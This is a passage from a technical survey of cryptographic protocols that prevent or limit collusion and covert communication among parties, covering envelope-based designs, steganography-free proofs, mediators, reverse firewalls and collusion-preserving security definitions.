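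At the end, the players exchange their envelopes simultaneously and read their results. Izmalkov and colleagues suggest using a device like the revolving trays in banks, a referee whom everyone can watch, or a player who would pay a penalty for misdirecting an envelope.

They want to replace the trusted mediator in auctions and similar economic mechanisms without giving the players new ways to coordinate. In one of their examples, only player 1 knows which of two equally likely situations the players are in, and player 2 has to choose the action that suits it. Player 2 can expect a payoff of at most 1 without a signal, but could expect 1.5 if player 1 could send a single bit. Such coordination may harm the people the mechanism was meant to serve, as when bidders coordinate in an auction. In *Perfect Implementation*, Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali (2010) argue that a mechanism may miss its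 objectives if its implementation disregards the players' privacy or assumes trust in a mediator.

In *Verifiably Secure Devices*, a later design, Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali shift nearly all the work from the players to a device, a single person or machine that handles the envelopes in public. For each bit of input, a player receives two envelopes and secretly either swaps them or leaves them in order. The device does the rest. It has exactly one permitted operation at each step, so anyone can check it and another device can take over if it stops. A correct run always produces the same public record, whatever the inputs are. The device sees random numbers while it works and could still reveal them once the computation is over.

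The paper also illustrates how much freedom this removes. A player with a 10-bit input has about 1,000 options in the ideal game, including aborting. In the 1987 protocol of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, the same player may easily have more than 2^1000, because every encryption and every challenge in a proof involves a choice.

### Envelopes have no digital counterpart

Alwen, shelat and Visconti argue that envelopes and ballot boxes, unlike many physical objects, cannot be built digitally. A sealed envelope perfectly hides its contents and perfectly fixes them, and no digital message can do both. A remote ballot box would need somebody to generate its randomness, and the security of the whole protocol would depend on that party. The players could instead use that party as the trusted party and have it compute the result.

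The remaining option, a physical meeting, would also be difficult to secure. Alwen, shelat and Visconti point out that the organisers would have to control how the envelopes travel, when every event takes place, any marks on the paper and even its temperature. They add that attackers have read computer screens from reflections on walls and listened to conversations by measuring the vibrations of window panes with lasers. The 2005 protocol also requires the players to meet before they receive their inputs, which is unrealistic for some auctions. In *Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator*, Ciampi, Lu and Zikas (2020) likewise say that physical presence, envelopes and opaque ballot boxes are too strong as assumptions and that nobody can instantiate them.

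The objection is weaker against the 2005 protocol than against the ballot-box protocols. Its players use envelopes only once, at the end of the setup phase, and Lepinski and colleagues note that any channel that delivers private messages simultaneously would work. A few organisations that stored a valuable model could plausibly arrange one such exchange. The security proof also requires the players to stay isolated for as long as the protocol runs, which would be much harder to arrange.

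### An honest setup message instead of an envelope

*Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge* (Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2022) replaces the envelopes with an assumption about timing. Each party publishes one message before it knows what it will have to prove. At least one of the two parties must be honest when these messages are published, but both may be dishonest afterwards. An observer who only reads the messages must then be able to detect any attempt at hidden communication.

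Their definition uses a test in which a dishonest sender receives a random bit after the setup and talks to a dishonest receiver through the protocol. The pair succeeds if the receiver names the bit correctly and the observer accepts the conversation. The protocol is free of steganography if no efficient pair succeeds with a probability noticeably above one half.

In the construction, the prover's setup message contains commitments to the random numbers the prover will use later, and the verifier's setup message contains a commitment to a challenge. The conversation itself has three messages, and the observer accepts only one version of it.

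A proof is zero-knowledge only if a simulator can produce a convincing conversation without knowing the witness, but uniqueness seems to rule out a second convincing conversation. Abdolmaleki and colleagues resolve this by having the verifier reveal the solution to a difficult problem halfway through. The simulator can read the solution, rewind the conversation and start again with it, which a real prover cannot do. Because a dishonest verifier could tell the prover the solution in advance, they make the solution useful only to someone who committed to 1 during the setup, while an honest prover commits to 0. If the verifier was dishonest in the setup, the prover must have been honest and committed to 0, so the solution is useless to the prover.

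If both parties are dishonest during the setup, such proofs are impossible except for problems that the verifier could solve efficiently alone.

A setup message of this kind can normally be used for only one proof. In principle, the parties could use each proof to certify the next setup message, but each setup message would have to be many times larger than the next, so they could do this only a few times. Abdolmaleki and colleagues avoid this growth with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. Both parties do the large computation themselves, and the prover only has to prove a short statement about the result.

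One of their examples resembles the problem of protecting model weights. A server holds a trained classifier and proves to its clients that each answer really comes from that classifier. If a virus infects the server, it can use the randomness in the proofs to leak the classifier a few bits at a time, and nobody watching the traffic will notice. With steganography-free proofs, a client learns no more from the infected server than from honest queries, provided the server published its setup message before the infection.

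Abdolmaleki and colleagues also propose their proofs for online poker, where players can't exchange envelopes. The theorem about broadcast still applies if all the messages are public. Two players who decide to cheat before the setup can choose their keys together, so each can read what the other receives. The honest setup message protects against a player who turns dishonest, or whose computer is hacked, after the setup, but it does not replace the envelopes when the cheating begins earlier.

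*Unique NIZKs and Steganography Detection* (Quach, Tyner and Wichs, 2025) removes the interaction between prover and verifier. The prover publishes a key once and can then give any number of proofs, each a single message with only one valid form. This key may come from a dishonest prover, unlike the prover's setup message in the older unique proofs. As before, the statement must have only one witness. The paper shows that without either this condition or the published key, unique proofs would require witness encryption, which needs much stronger assumptions. The new proofs base their security on learning with errors, a problem about solving noisy linear equations, while earlier constructions of this kind relied on quadratic residuosity.

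They also found and repaired a subtle circular argument in the earlier work on unique proofs. The 2005 collusion-free protocol needs only a weaker kind of unique proof, for a limited number of statements, and Lepinski and colleagues based that kind on a different construction.

Quach and colleagues use the new proofs to build a monitor that can detect steganographic leaks from any computation by watching its messages. A passive monitor detects an irregular message only after it has been sent. That is soon enough in poker, because the honest players can stop the hand, but a server that put part of a classifier into an irregular message would already have leaked it.

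## Mediated protocols: re-randomising every message

Someone who controls the line, unlike a passive monitor, can change every message in transit, so it no longer matters which of several valid messages the sender chose. Alwen, shelat and Visconti built collusion-free protocols on this idea in 2008. In their mediated model, each party is connected only to a mediator, forming a star network. The mediator adds fresh randomness to the messages, whereas the envelope protocols removed randomness until a sender had only one acceptable message.

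This approach needs no sealed paper. Alwen, shelat and Visconti think any modern router could serve as the mediator, because many routers already perform similar cryptographic operations on the data they relay.

### Removing a hidden message

Re-randomising a message replaces its randomness but keeps its meaning. ElGamal encryption, a relative of the signature scheme that Simmons used, allows this. If the prime is again 23, the base is 5 and the receiver's secret key is 7, then the public key is 5^7 = 17 modulo 23. To encrypt the number 6, the sender draws a random r and sends the pair (5^r, 6·17^r).

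Suppose the sender picks r = 3 as a signal to the receiver. The pair is (10, 15), and the receiver can recognise 10 as 5^3. The mediator draws its own random number, 6, and multiplies the first entry by 5^6 and the second by 17^6, which gives (11, 19). The receiver still decrypts this to the message, 6. But the first entry is now 5^9 and could just as well have been any other power of 5, so the receiver can't recover the signal. The mediator used only the public key and did not learn the message.

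Alwen, shelat and Visconti demonstrate their model on a commitment. Com(m, r) stands for a commitment to a value m made with the random number r.

1. The sender sends c = Com(m, r) to the mediator and proves in zero knowledge that they know m and r.
2. The mediator draws a random r′ and sends the receiver c′ = Com(c, r′), which is a commitment to the commitment.
3. To open it, the sender gives m and r to the mediator, who passes on only m.
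4. The mediator proves to the receiver in zero knowledge that c′ = Com(Com(m, r), r′) for some r and r′.

The sender could have hidden a message in c or r, but the receiver sees neither. In an ordinary commitment, the sender would open c by revealing r; here the mediator's proof replaces that step.

The sender must also be unable to infer anything about c′. If they knew two of its bits, they could abort the run unless those bits matched the message they wanted to send. This would be rejection sampling again, with aborted runs instead of discarded messages. The mediator therefore keeps r′ secret from the sender, so that neither party can infer anything about what the other sees.

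In this simple version, the mediator reads m when the sender opens the commitment. Alwen, shelat and Visconti also sketch a version in which the sender encrypts m with the receiver's public key and the mediator re-randomises the encrypted text, so only the receiver can read m.

In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier can also send hidden information to the prover. In a classic example, the prover claims to know how to colour the points of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The prover commits to the colours, the verifier names a line, and the prover reveals the colours at its two ends. If the graph has 1,024 lines, the verifier can send 10 hidden bits by choosing which line to name. In the mediated version, the mediator secretly shuffles the numbering of the lines before each round, so the prover receives a request for a random line. The mediator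 commits to the shuffle in advance and later proves that it kept to it. Otherwise, a dishonest mediator could help a cheating prover by steering every request to a line whose ends have different colours.

### Any computation through a mediator

Commitments and proofs involve only two parties. In 2009, Alwen, Katz and colleagues extended the model to any number of parties and any efficiently computable function, assuming that suitable trapdoor permutations exist. In their construction, the parties run an ordinary MPC protocol that sends every message by broadcast, but they don't see its messages. The mediator takes part in this inner protocol as an additional party, and the protocol must protect the honest parties' inputs no matter how many of the others, including the mediator, are corrupt.

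The parties first commit to their inputs. Each party then tosses coins jointly with the mediator. The party receives random numbers that it did not choose, and the mediator receives a commitment to them. After this, the party has no choices left to make in the inner protocol.

Suppose it is bidder A's turn to send a message in an auction. A can't compute the message alone, because it depends on earlier messages, which A has only as unopened commitments. The mediator can open the commitments but doesn't know A's bid. The two therefore run a secure two-party computation. A supplies the bid and the random numbers, and the mediator supplies the openings. Only the mediator receives the result, which is A's next message. Since A never sees the message, A can't keep trying new random numbers until it encodes a signal to another bidder.

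The mediator then sends bidders B and C separate commitments to the message, each made with fresh, independent randomness. B and C cannot read the commitments or use them to distinguish one action by A from another.

These steps would be enough if the mediator were always honest. The rest of the construction protects the bidders from a mediator who isn't.

A dishonest mediator could alter A's message before committing to it, so the two-party computation also produces A's signature on the message. Every later computation checks the signatures on all the earlier messages and gives no output if any of them is invalid. If B and C could read the signatures, A could hide information in them, but B and C receive them only inside commitments.

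If A is dishonest too, signatures are not enough, because A can sign two different messages and the mediator can give B a commitment to one and C a commitment to the other. The inner protocol is secure only if everyone gets the same message, so Alwen, Katz and colleagues add a procedure they call mediator broadcast. Each bidder signs the commitment they received and returns the signature. The mediator then sends every bidder a new commitment to all the commitments and signatures, and proves to them in zero knowledge that all the bidders signed commitments to the same message. An honest bidder signs only one commitment per round, so two honest bidders can't end up with different messages.

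A dishonest mediator might also run computations with several honest bidders at once and use what it receives in one to cheat in another. The two-party protocols must therefore remain secure when a limited number of them overlap.

At the end, the mediator runs one more two-party computation with each bidder, and only that bidder receives a result. By then the mediator has read every message of the inner protocol, but it still can't infer the bids because the inner protocol hides them from its own participants.

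The construction proves that such protocols exist, but it would be very slow. Each two-party computation has to open and check every earlier message, so the number of checks grows with the square of the number of messages. If the parties send 1,023 messages in sequence, they need about 520,000 checks, all inside secure computations.

### When the mediator is dishonest

With an honest mediator, the protocol is collusion-free even if every other party is dishonest, whereas the 2005 protocol with envelopes needs at least one honest player.

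The separate simulators in the definition are not given the identities of the other dishonest parties. Alwen, shelat and Visconti explain why this matters using the example of two dishonest parties who have never been in contact and use a protocol run to exchange telephone numbers. If each simulator had everyone's strategy from the start, the definition would count such a protocol as collusion-free, because the simulators would already have the numbers.

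If the mediator is dishonest, the corrupted parties can communicate freely through it. The protocol still gives the guarantees of ordinary MPC, so the honest parties' inputs stay private and their outputs are correct. These guarantees are called fallback security.

Fallback security also means that players rely on the mediator only to prevent collusion, whereas they would have to trust the operator of a remote ballot box with everything. The FCC, for example, could mediate a spectrum auction. It has an interest in preventing collusion among bidders, and an insider who cheated could neither read the bids nor falsify the result.

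The fallback to ordinary MPC security protects less when the corrupted parties together already hold the secret. A dishonest mediator could pass shares of a model's weights between holders, and ordinary MPC security does not protect the weights if the corrupt holders have enough shares to reconstruct them.

A dishonest mediator can also cut off any party. The others can't tell whether the mediator dropped the connection or the party itself stopped. Ciampi and colleagues later proved that earlier collusion-preserving protocols, in their fallback mode, cannot identify the culprit.

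### Forking the parties into separate groups

The parties communicate only through the mediator, so a dishonest mediator can divide them into groups that each believe they are taking part in the full computation. In this attack, called forking, the mediator plays the missing parties in each group and chooses their inputs.

Forking can destroy privacy even when each computation is secure. Suppose three companies want to compute their total losses without revealing their individual figures. The mediator runs the protocol with company A alone, pretends to be B and C, and enters zero for both. The total is then A's loss, which the mediator learns because it receives the result in place of B and C.

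To prevent this, the parties need to recognise each other's messages. They can do this with signatures if everyone has the same list of public keys. Alwen, Katz and colleagues analyse two ways to set up this list.

An outside party can distribute the keys. It has to make sure that everyone gets the same list, but it doesn't have to check that the parties generated their keys honestly. A public key looks random, so a party can hide a message in it. Parties who know each other's keys can also adapt their strategies to who is taking part. Alwen, Katz and colleagues still find this model meaningful, because the parties can generate their keys before they receive their inputs and even before they agree on what to compute.

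The other way is to have the mediator distribute the keys, assuming that even a dishonest mediator behaves honestly during this first stage. Each party then receives only commitments to the other parties' keys, so the keys can't carry messages. This gives a stronger form of collusion-freeness but requires more trust in the mediator. The 2008 protocols make a similar assumption, which Alwen, shelat and Visconti compare to a public bulletin board where the mediator posts everyone's key.

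Alwen, shelat and Visconti also deal with a party who chooses a weak key so that an accomplice can break it. In their set-up, the party and the mediator toss coins together, only the party sees the result, and the party must prove that it generated its key from those coins. This does not stop a mediator from registering an invented participant at the start. The parties would need other evidence that every registered participant exists.

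### Aborts as signals

A party that can't hide anything in its messages can still communicate by choosing when to stop sending them. In the 2008 protocols, the other parties notice at once when a party quits, so its choice among r rounds communicates about log₂ r bits. With 1,024 rounds, a party can send 10 bits by aborting.

Earlier definitions recorded only whether a party had aborted. Alwen, shelat and Visconti made the leak explicit by attaching a round number to each abort in the ideal world. They conjectured that no protocol could avoid this leak.

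Alwen, Katz and colleagues disproved the conjecture. In their protocol, the mediator hides an abort until the end. If bidder A stops responding, the mediator can't produce a signed message on A's behalf, so it sends the others commitments to a dummy value. B and C can't open these commitments, so they continue without noticing the abort. Their later two-party computations with the mediator give no output once a dummy is present, so the mediator fills the remaining rounds with dummies too. At the end, B and C learn that the computation failed, but not who stopped, how many did, or when.

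An abort therefore communicates a single bit. The bit also can't depend on the result, because in the ideal world the party must decide whether to abort before it sees any output.

The difference grows when the parties run a protocol many times. To pass on a 128-bit key by aborting, a party would need 13 runs at 10 bits each, and all 13 would fail. At one bit per run it would need 128 runs, about half of which would fail if the key were random. An honest mediator detects which party stops responding and could exclude it long before then. However, the security definition covers only a single run and includes no such rule.

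### Bidders searched and seated in separate rooms

Alwen, Katz and colleagues give a real auction as an example that fits their model. The Maccabi Health Fund, a large health insurer and care provider in Israel, invited several insurance companies to bid. At Maccabi's offices, staff searched the bidders for mobile phones and other wireless devices and seated them in separate rooms with no way to contact the outside world. An auctioneer went from room to room, told each bidder the results of the previous round and took the next bid. Alwen, Katz and colleagues point out that a server could have replaced the auctioneer.

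Such a server would have improved on the auctioneer because it could have run the auction without learning the bids. But it could not have replaced the search or the separate rooms, because the theorem assumes that the parties can communicate only through the mediator. At Maccabi, the staff and the walls made this true.

Alwen, shelat and Visconti present the mediator as a way to avoid the demanding physical engineering that envelopes require, since the parties can be far apart and exchange only data. This argument holds only for messages that pass through the mediator. Distant bidders can still telephone each other, and nobody could have kept the bidders in the FCC's five-month auction in guarded rooms. A mediator also cannot remove signals that the task itself allows, such as codes in the last digits of published bids.

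### Reverse firewalls and sanitisers

Cryptographers have proposed two other kinds of filter that resemble the mediator but deal with different threats.

| Filter | Whose messages it changes | Threat | Channels that must not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Those of all parties | Dishonest parties coordinate through the protocol | Any link between parties that bypasses the mediator |
| Reverse firewall | Those that one party sends and receives | The party's own computer leaks its secrets | Any link from the computer that bypasses the firewall |
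| Sanitiser | Those of all senders | A sender reaches a receiver whom the rules put off limits | Any link from senders to receivers that bypasses the sanitiser |

Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz wrote *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (2015) in response to Edward Snowden's revelations that the US National Security Agency had tampered with hardware on its way to customers and put a backdoor into a cryptographic standard. They ask how an honest user, Alice, can be safe if somebody has manipulated her computer. They propose putting a second machine between her computer and the outside world to re-randomise the messages she sends and receives.

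A reverse firewall must let the protocol work as usual when Alice's computer behaves correctly, keep the protocol secure even if her computer misbehaves, and prevent her computer from leaking anything through it. The firewall shares no secrets with Alice, and the protocol must also be secure without it if her computer works correctly. Alice can put several firewalls in a row, and only one of them has to work.

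Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz distinguish their firewall, which only modifies one party's traffic as it passes, from the mediator, which receives everyone's messages and can exchange messages with the parties in any order. They also note that the 2005 collusion-free protocol would be completely insecure in their setting, because its set-up phase contains a subliminal channel. Poker players have no cards to reveal during the set-up, but a manipulated computer may already contain its owner's secrets and could leak them through this channel.

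In *Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs*, Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen extended firewalls to computations among n parties. Up to n − 1 parties may be fully malicious. The remaining parties' computers may also be manipulated, provided each still carries out the computation correctly and has a firewall. The firewalls re-randomise the commitments in the protocol and adjust the zero-knowledge proofs to match.

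Such a firewall would help an honest holder of weight shares whose server was infected with software that leaks the share through protocol messages. It would not stop holders who collude willingly. Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen assume a monolithic adversary, and a holder who wanted to leak a share could unplug the firewall.

Chakraborty, Ganesh and Sarkar (2022) observe that all known firewalls modify messages that have a suitable mathematical structure, which limits them to protocols based on public-key operations. Systems that compute on additive shares get much of their speed from avoiding such operations. The 2020 protocol for n parties also needed a trusted set-up. Chakraborty, Ganesh and colleagues later removed this requirement in *Reverse Firewalls for Adaptively Secure MPC without Setup*.

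A firewall can itself be corrupted. In *Universally Composable Subversion-Resilient Cryptography*, Chakraborty, Magri and colleagues modelled firewalls in protocols that run alongside others, but they could not prove any security for an honest party behind a corrupted firewall. Arnold, Berndt and colleagues (2023) take up this gap in *Protection Against Subversion Corruptions via Reverse Firewalls* and point out that a firewall gives attackers a new target. Fallback security covers the corresponding case of a corrupted mediator.

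The sanitiser is part of access control encryption, which Ivan Damgård and colleagues proposed in 2016 to enforce rules about who may send information to whom. Ordinary encryption can stop an employee without clearance from reading secret documents, but it can't stop an employee with clearance, or a virus on that employee's computer, from sending secrets to someone without it. All messages therefore pass through the sanitiser, which processes them without needing the rules, the sender's identity or the content, and publishes the results to everyone.

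In one simple construction, authorised senders and the sanitiser share a secret number, say 40. The sender encrypts a number k and the message m separately. The sanitiser draws a random s and, without decrypting anything, computes an encryption of (k − 40)·s + m. An authorised sender uses k = 40, so the first term is zero and the receiver gets m. If an unauthorised sender guesses 41, the receiver gets s + m, which is random whatever m is. A system with many roles uses one such scheme for each receiver and gives senders the secret numbers only for the receivers they may address.

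*Strengthening Access Control Encryption* (Badertscher, Matt and Maurer, 2017) showed that the original security definition was too weak to rule out realistic attacks. *On Access Control Encryption without Sanitization* (Boschini, Damgård and Orlandi, 2022) found that corrupted users can be restricted to some extent even if nobody sanitises the messages.

The sanitiser's rules are more flexible than a mediator's because they can allow one pair to communicate and forbid another. But the sanitiser only controls who can message whom, while the mediator of Alwen, Katz and colleagues also lets the parties compute a joint result from their private inputs. A dishonest sanitiser still can't read the messages, but it can forward a forbidden one unchanged.

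## Collusion-preserving protocols: security when outside channels exist

The mediated protocols guarantee that dishonest parties cannot communicate if the mediator is their only link. The proofs don't cover parties who have a second link, however narrow. Real parties usually have one, such as a telephone or another protocol running at the same time. *Collusion-Preserving Computation* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2012) therefore includes the outside link in the definition of security. A collusion-preserving protocol leaves that link open, but guarantees that running the protocol lets the parties communicate no more than they could through the link and an ideal trusted party.

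### An environment that carries messages

The definition builds on the framework that *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) introduced for protocols that run alongside others. The framework represents everything outside the protocol as one efficient program, the environment Z. Z sets the parties' inputs, reads their outputs and exchanges messages with the attacker throughout the run. At the end, it outputs a guess about whether it interacted with the real protocol or the ideal functionality.

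In Canetti's model, the environment Z interacts with a single attacker. Alwen and colleagues give each party i its own attacker A_i, which can corrupt only that party and has no direct link to the other attackers. Each attacker has a separate simulator, Sim_i, which depends only on A_i. The attackers can still communicate through Z, which interacts with all of them and so models an outside channel such as a telephone line.

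The definition calls the parties' legitimate means of communication the resource, R. It can be a broadcast channel, a set of envelopes or a mediator. The parties may also use a set-up G, such as a registry of public keys, which other protocols can share. A protocol π that uses R and G is a collusion-preserving realisation of a functionality F if there are efficient simulators Sim = (Sim_1, …, Sim_n) such that, for all attackers A = (A_1, …, A_n) and every efficient environment Z,

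CP-EXEC(π, A, Z; G, R) ≈ CP-EXEC(Sim(A), Z; G, F).

The left side is the distribution of Z's output after a real run, and the right side is the distribution after an ideal run in which Sim_i(A_i) replaces each A_i. ≈ means the two are indistinguishable. The simulators have to work for every Z, so they can't rely on knowing how much information Z will carry.

If Z carries c bits between the attackers, it carries the same c bits in the ideal world, where the simulators can exchange only those bits and whatever F lets through. If the real attackers could exchange more, Z could detect this by giving one of them a random string and checking whether another can output it. The protocol must therefore not let attackers exchange more than Z and F already allow.

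In a vote among eight candidates with secret ballots and a public winner, one voter can choose the winner if everyone else abstains, and so pass log₂ 8 = 3 bits to an accomplice. If the two also have a 10-bit outside channel, a collusion-preserving voting protocol limits their communication to 13 bits in total.

If Z carries nothing while the protocol runs, the guarantee is roughly that of a collusion-free protocol. If Z carries everything, the attackers can coordinate as well as a single attacker could, and only the ordinary guarantees of MPC remain. *Collusion Preserving Computation*, Alwen's 2011 doctoral thesis on the same work, proves that every collusion-preserving protocol keeps these ordinary guarantees, because it is also secure in the usual composable sense.

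The budget makes sense only if the simulators can use F only once. If F were a one-bit channel and they could use it without limit, they could exchange any number of bits, and a protocol that leaked a whole file would count as a realisation of a one-bit channel. Ordinary definitions don't need this rule, because a single attacker already knows everything the corrupt parties could tell each other.

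### A short password for a longer message

A protocol can be collusion-free and still multiply any outside communication between the parties. Alwen and colleagues prove this by adding two instructions to a collusion-free protocol that uses a mediator.

1. Party 1 may send the mediator a message m of 2λ bits. The mediator draws a random password r of λ bits, sends it to party 1 and stores both.
2. Party 2 may send the mediator a string of λ bits. If the string equals r, the mediator sends m to party 2. Otherwise it does nothing.

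Without an outside channel, party 2 can only guess the password, and with λ = 128 each guess succeeds with probability 2^-128. Party 1's simulator answers its attacker's message with a random password that it picks itself, and party 2's simulator ignores any string its attacker submits. Their behaviour differs from the real mediator's only after a correct guess, so the modified protocol is still collusion-free.

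If the two parties also have an outside channel of 128 bits, party 1 can send the password over it. Party 2 then shows the password to the mediator, which hands over all 256 bits of m. An environment can detect this by giving party 1's attacker a random m, carrying the password to party 2's attacker and checking whether m comes back.

In the real world, the check always succeeds. In the ideal world, if the ideal functionality carries no information, party 1's simulator can pass on only 128 bits. These have 2^128 possible values, while m has 2^256, so any simulator for party 2 outputs the right m with probability at most 1/2^128. The modified protocol is therefore not collusion-preserving.

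The mediator could keep a message m of any practical length behind the same password, and the protocol would still be collusion-free by the same argument. A designer who checked only for collusion-freeness might therefore approve a protocol in which one short telephone call releases a large file.

The 128 bits may also come from another protocol. If the parties run a second protocol with a subliminal channel, they can send the password through it, even though each protocol might look harmless when studied alone.

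### Building larger protocols from smaller ones

Because Z can stand for any other activity, designers can use collusion-preserving protocols as building blocks. If π is a collusion-preserving substitute for φ, the composition theorem guarantees that replacing φ with π in a larger protocol produces a collusion-preserving substitute for the original larger protocol. The components may share information with other protocols only through the set-up G.

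Alwen proves this by contradiction. If some environment could detect the replacement, one could build a second environment that runs the first one and all of the large protocol except the component. The second environment could then distinguish π from φ, which contradicts the assumption. The proof is simpler because it only has to consider attackers who relay messages between Z and the resource, since Z can carry out any more complex strategy itself.

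The envelope and ballot-box protocols don't compose in this way, because they need an honest player who watches for forbidden communication. Suppose three parties run a protocol in which each pair also runs a smaller protocol. If parties 1 and 2 are both dishonest, no honest player watches their smaller protocol, so they can tell each other anything. This may ruin the larger protocol for party 3.

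Izmalkov, Micali and Lepinski avoid the problem by having all the players observe every smaller protocol. With 100 players, 98 others would have to watch each of the 4,950 pairs. A collusion-preserving protocol doesn't need observers, because its guarantee has to hold even when every party is dishonest.

### Timing as a shared signal

Dishonest parties can also benefit from knowing when things happen. Suppose an ideal functionality takes one input from each party and returns a result at once, while the real protocol needs 50 rounds. Z tells every attacker to follow the protocol and report each step. The reports arrive in a fixed order, because nobody can finish round 8 before the others have sent their round 7 messages.

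The simulators can't reproduce this order. Each one can count its own activations by Z but not the others', so it can't determine which round to report or when to deliver the result. Alwen and colleagues call this synchronisation pollution. The protocol gives the dishonest parties more shared timing than the functionality would.

For instance, two bidders without a common clock could use the rounds of one protocol to time their moves in a parallel auction. Earlier definitions of collusion-freeness miss this because they compare the records only after the run, so each simulator can write its whole record in one go.

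Alwen and colleagues solve the problem partly by changing the functionality and partly by improving the mediator. They wrap F in a shell and call the result F̂. The shell gets the number of rounds in the protocol from one simulator and withholds all results until every party has been active in that many rounds. Anyone who asks earlier gets an empty answer, so the simulators learn when the result is due but nothing else about the timing.

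The mediator has to hide everything else in the real protocol. A party might try to learn whether the others have moved on by asking the mediator twice for the next step. If the round hasn't changed, the mediator repeats the computation and returns fresh commitments to the same content. Since the party can't open the commitments, it can't tell a repeated step from a new one.

The parties still get a common signal when the results are ready. In their conference slides, Alwen and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could avoid this too. Earlier protocols reveal more. Everyone sees the public steps of an envelope protocol, and the mediated protocol of 2009 doesn't hide its current stage from dishonest parties. These protocols are safe to run one after another but may not be safe to run at the same time.

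### What any resource must provide

The definition works with any resource, but Alwen and colleagues found that a resource powerful enough to support every reasonable task must isolate the parties, have its own randomness and be programmable. They reached all three conclusions by considering runs in which every party is dishonest, so that only the resource limits what the parties can do.

A resource isolates the parties if it lets them communicate no more than the task does. Suppose the task lets party 1 pass at most d bits to party 2, but the resource lets it pass c > d bits. Z gives party 1's attacker a random string of c bits and waits for party 2's attacker to repeat it. This always works with the resource, but the simulators can pass only d bits through the ideal functionality, so they succeed with probability at most 1/2^(c−d). A different protocol would not help, because dishonest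 parties can ignore it and use the resource directly.

This rules out most ordinary means of communication. A broadcast channel or a network connecting every pair of parties, encrypted or not, can carry any number of bits, so neither can support a task meant to limit communication.

How much isolation the parties need depends on the task. The vote among eight candidates allows at most 3 bits of communication, but a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, has no such limit. Alwen describes how dishonest bidders can use the price as a message. To send the number 82, one bidder bids 82, the accomplice bids 256 and the others bid zero. The accomplice then wins and pays 82.

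The argument for randomness uses a joint coin toss. Two parties want a random bit that neither can influence, and the ideal functionality gives them that bit but no way to communicate. If the resource has no randomness of its own, the result depends only on the random numbers the parties choose.

Before the run, party 1 can agree with party 2 on the numbers party 1 will use. The result must still depend on party 2's numbers, or a dishonest party 1 could dictate the result to an honest party 2. Party 2 can therefore find numbers that give heads and others that give tails, and send party 1 a bit by choosing between them. The simulators can't reproduce this, so the resource has to contribute randomness that no party controls.

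Programmability means that somebody can configure the resource for the task. This is necessary because no single fixed resource can support every task. To support a channel that carries exactly two bits, a resource must let dishonest parties pass two bits, and the isolation argument shows that this is too permissive for a channel that carries only one bit. The mediator must therefore have some information about the task. Ciampi and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of mediated protocols, but no resource meant to support all tasks can avoid it entirely.

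These results partly answer the objection that a mediator is too strong an assumption. Alwen and colleagues consider the mediator one of the simplest digital resources with all three properties. They say the envelope and ballot-box models implicitly have these properties too, although Alwen notes that those models stop isolating the players if every player is dishonest. Every alternative to the mediator also requires isolation, so that requirement is not a reason to prefer one of them.

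The answer is incomplete, because the proofs show only that the three properties are necessary. A resource weaker than this mediator might still be sufficient, and a single task may need less than a resource that works for all tasks. The proofs also don't make isolation easier to arrange. Ciampi and colleagues, who later replaced the mediator with hardware tokens, use the term "extreme isolation" for set-ups where parties can communicate only through a star network, and consider them arguably unrealistic.

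### A mediator for every task

A trusted mediator could collect the inputs and compute the result itself. This would satisfy the definition but would protect nobody from a dishonest mediator. Alwen and colleagues therefore also require fallback security, meaning that the protocol must still realise F in the ordinary composable sense if someone replaces the mediator with any other resource, however malicious. They use a version of composable security that *Universally Composable Security with Global Setup* (Canetti, Dodis and colleagues, 2007) developed for protocols that share a set-up.

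Their general feasibility theorem covers nearly all tasks. Given a suitable set-up, every functionality F that meets two standard conditions has a mediator M_F and a protocol that uses M_F to realise F̂ in the collusion-preserving sense, with the required fallback security. The conditions are that F's behaviour does not depend on which parties are dishonest, and that a dishonest party can abort, in which case nobody gets a result.

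A registry of public keys can serve as the set-up if it ensures that all parties know their own secret keys. The proof assumes that the attackers choose whom to corrupt before the run. It also relies on decisional Diffie–Hellman, a standard assumption that underlies ElGamal encryption. The parties can register before they receive their inputs, as in the 2009 protocol, and reuse their keys in any number of later runs.

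As in the 2009 protocol, the mediator runs an inner MPC protocol on the parties' behalf, using secure two-party computations with each of them. Commitments hold each party's state: its input, its random numbers, the messages it has received and the current round number. The party can open the commitments to its input and random numbers, and the mediator can open the rest, so neither can read the whole state alone. In each round, their joint computation checks that the openings match the commitments, carries out one step of the inner protocol and produces fresh commitments to the new state.

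If the mediator is honest, a party sees its own input, its random numbers, some commitments it can't open and the result. A simulator can produce all of this without knowing what the other parties are doing, using commitments to dummy values. Dishonest parties therefore can't have learnt anything from each other through the protocol.

A dishonest mediator can read, change or drop the inner protocol's messages. So can an attacker who controls a network, and Alwen and colleagues start from an inner protocol that already withstands such attackers. The mediator can't change a party's state, because the two-party computation rejects openings that don't match the commitments. Alwen also identifies the worst possible mediator, which passes everything it receives to one attacker and delivers whatever that attacker tells it to. A protocol that is secure with this mediator is secure with any other.

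The 2012 construction doesn't need the mediator broadcast of the 2009 version because the inner protocol authenticates its own messages. The construction would still be very slow. With ten parties and 100 rounds, the mediator would have to run at least 1,000 two-party computations, each on a state with room for 900 messages. Alwen and colleagues name efficient protocols for auctions as an open problem.

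Collusion-preserving protocols apply mainly to games and auctions that take place at the same time. For example, a telecom company may care little about winning the patent for a wireless technology if it simultaneously loses the radio spectrum the technology needs. Alwen and colleagues show that a protocol with a mediator can replace one trusted auctioneer without noticeably changing the payoffs or equilibria across the whole set of games, provided that no player ever gains by aborting. The bidders must still trust the mediator to keep them isolated and to deliver the results fairly.

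### One attacker for each end of every line

Canetti and Vald (2012), in *Universally Composable Security With Local Adversaries*, propose an alternative framework that divides the attackers further, with one for each ordered pair of parties. With parties A, B, C and D, one attacker handles C's end of the line to D, another handles D's end of that line, and a third handles C's end of the line to A. A message from C to D passes through the attacker at C's end, then Z, then the attacker at D's end.

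| Framework | Attackers for four parties | What stays the same when a protocol replaces the trusted party |
|---|---|---|
| Universal composability | 1 | The effect on the outside world |
| Collusion preservation | 4 | The effect on each party |
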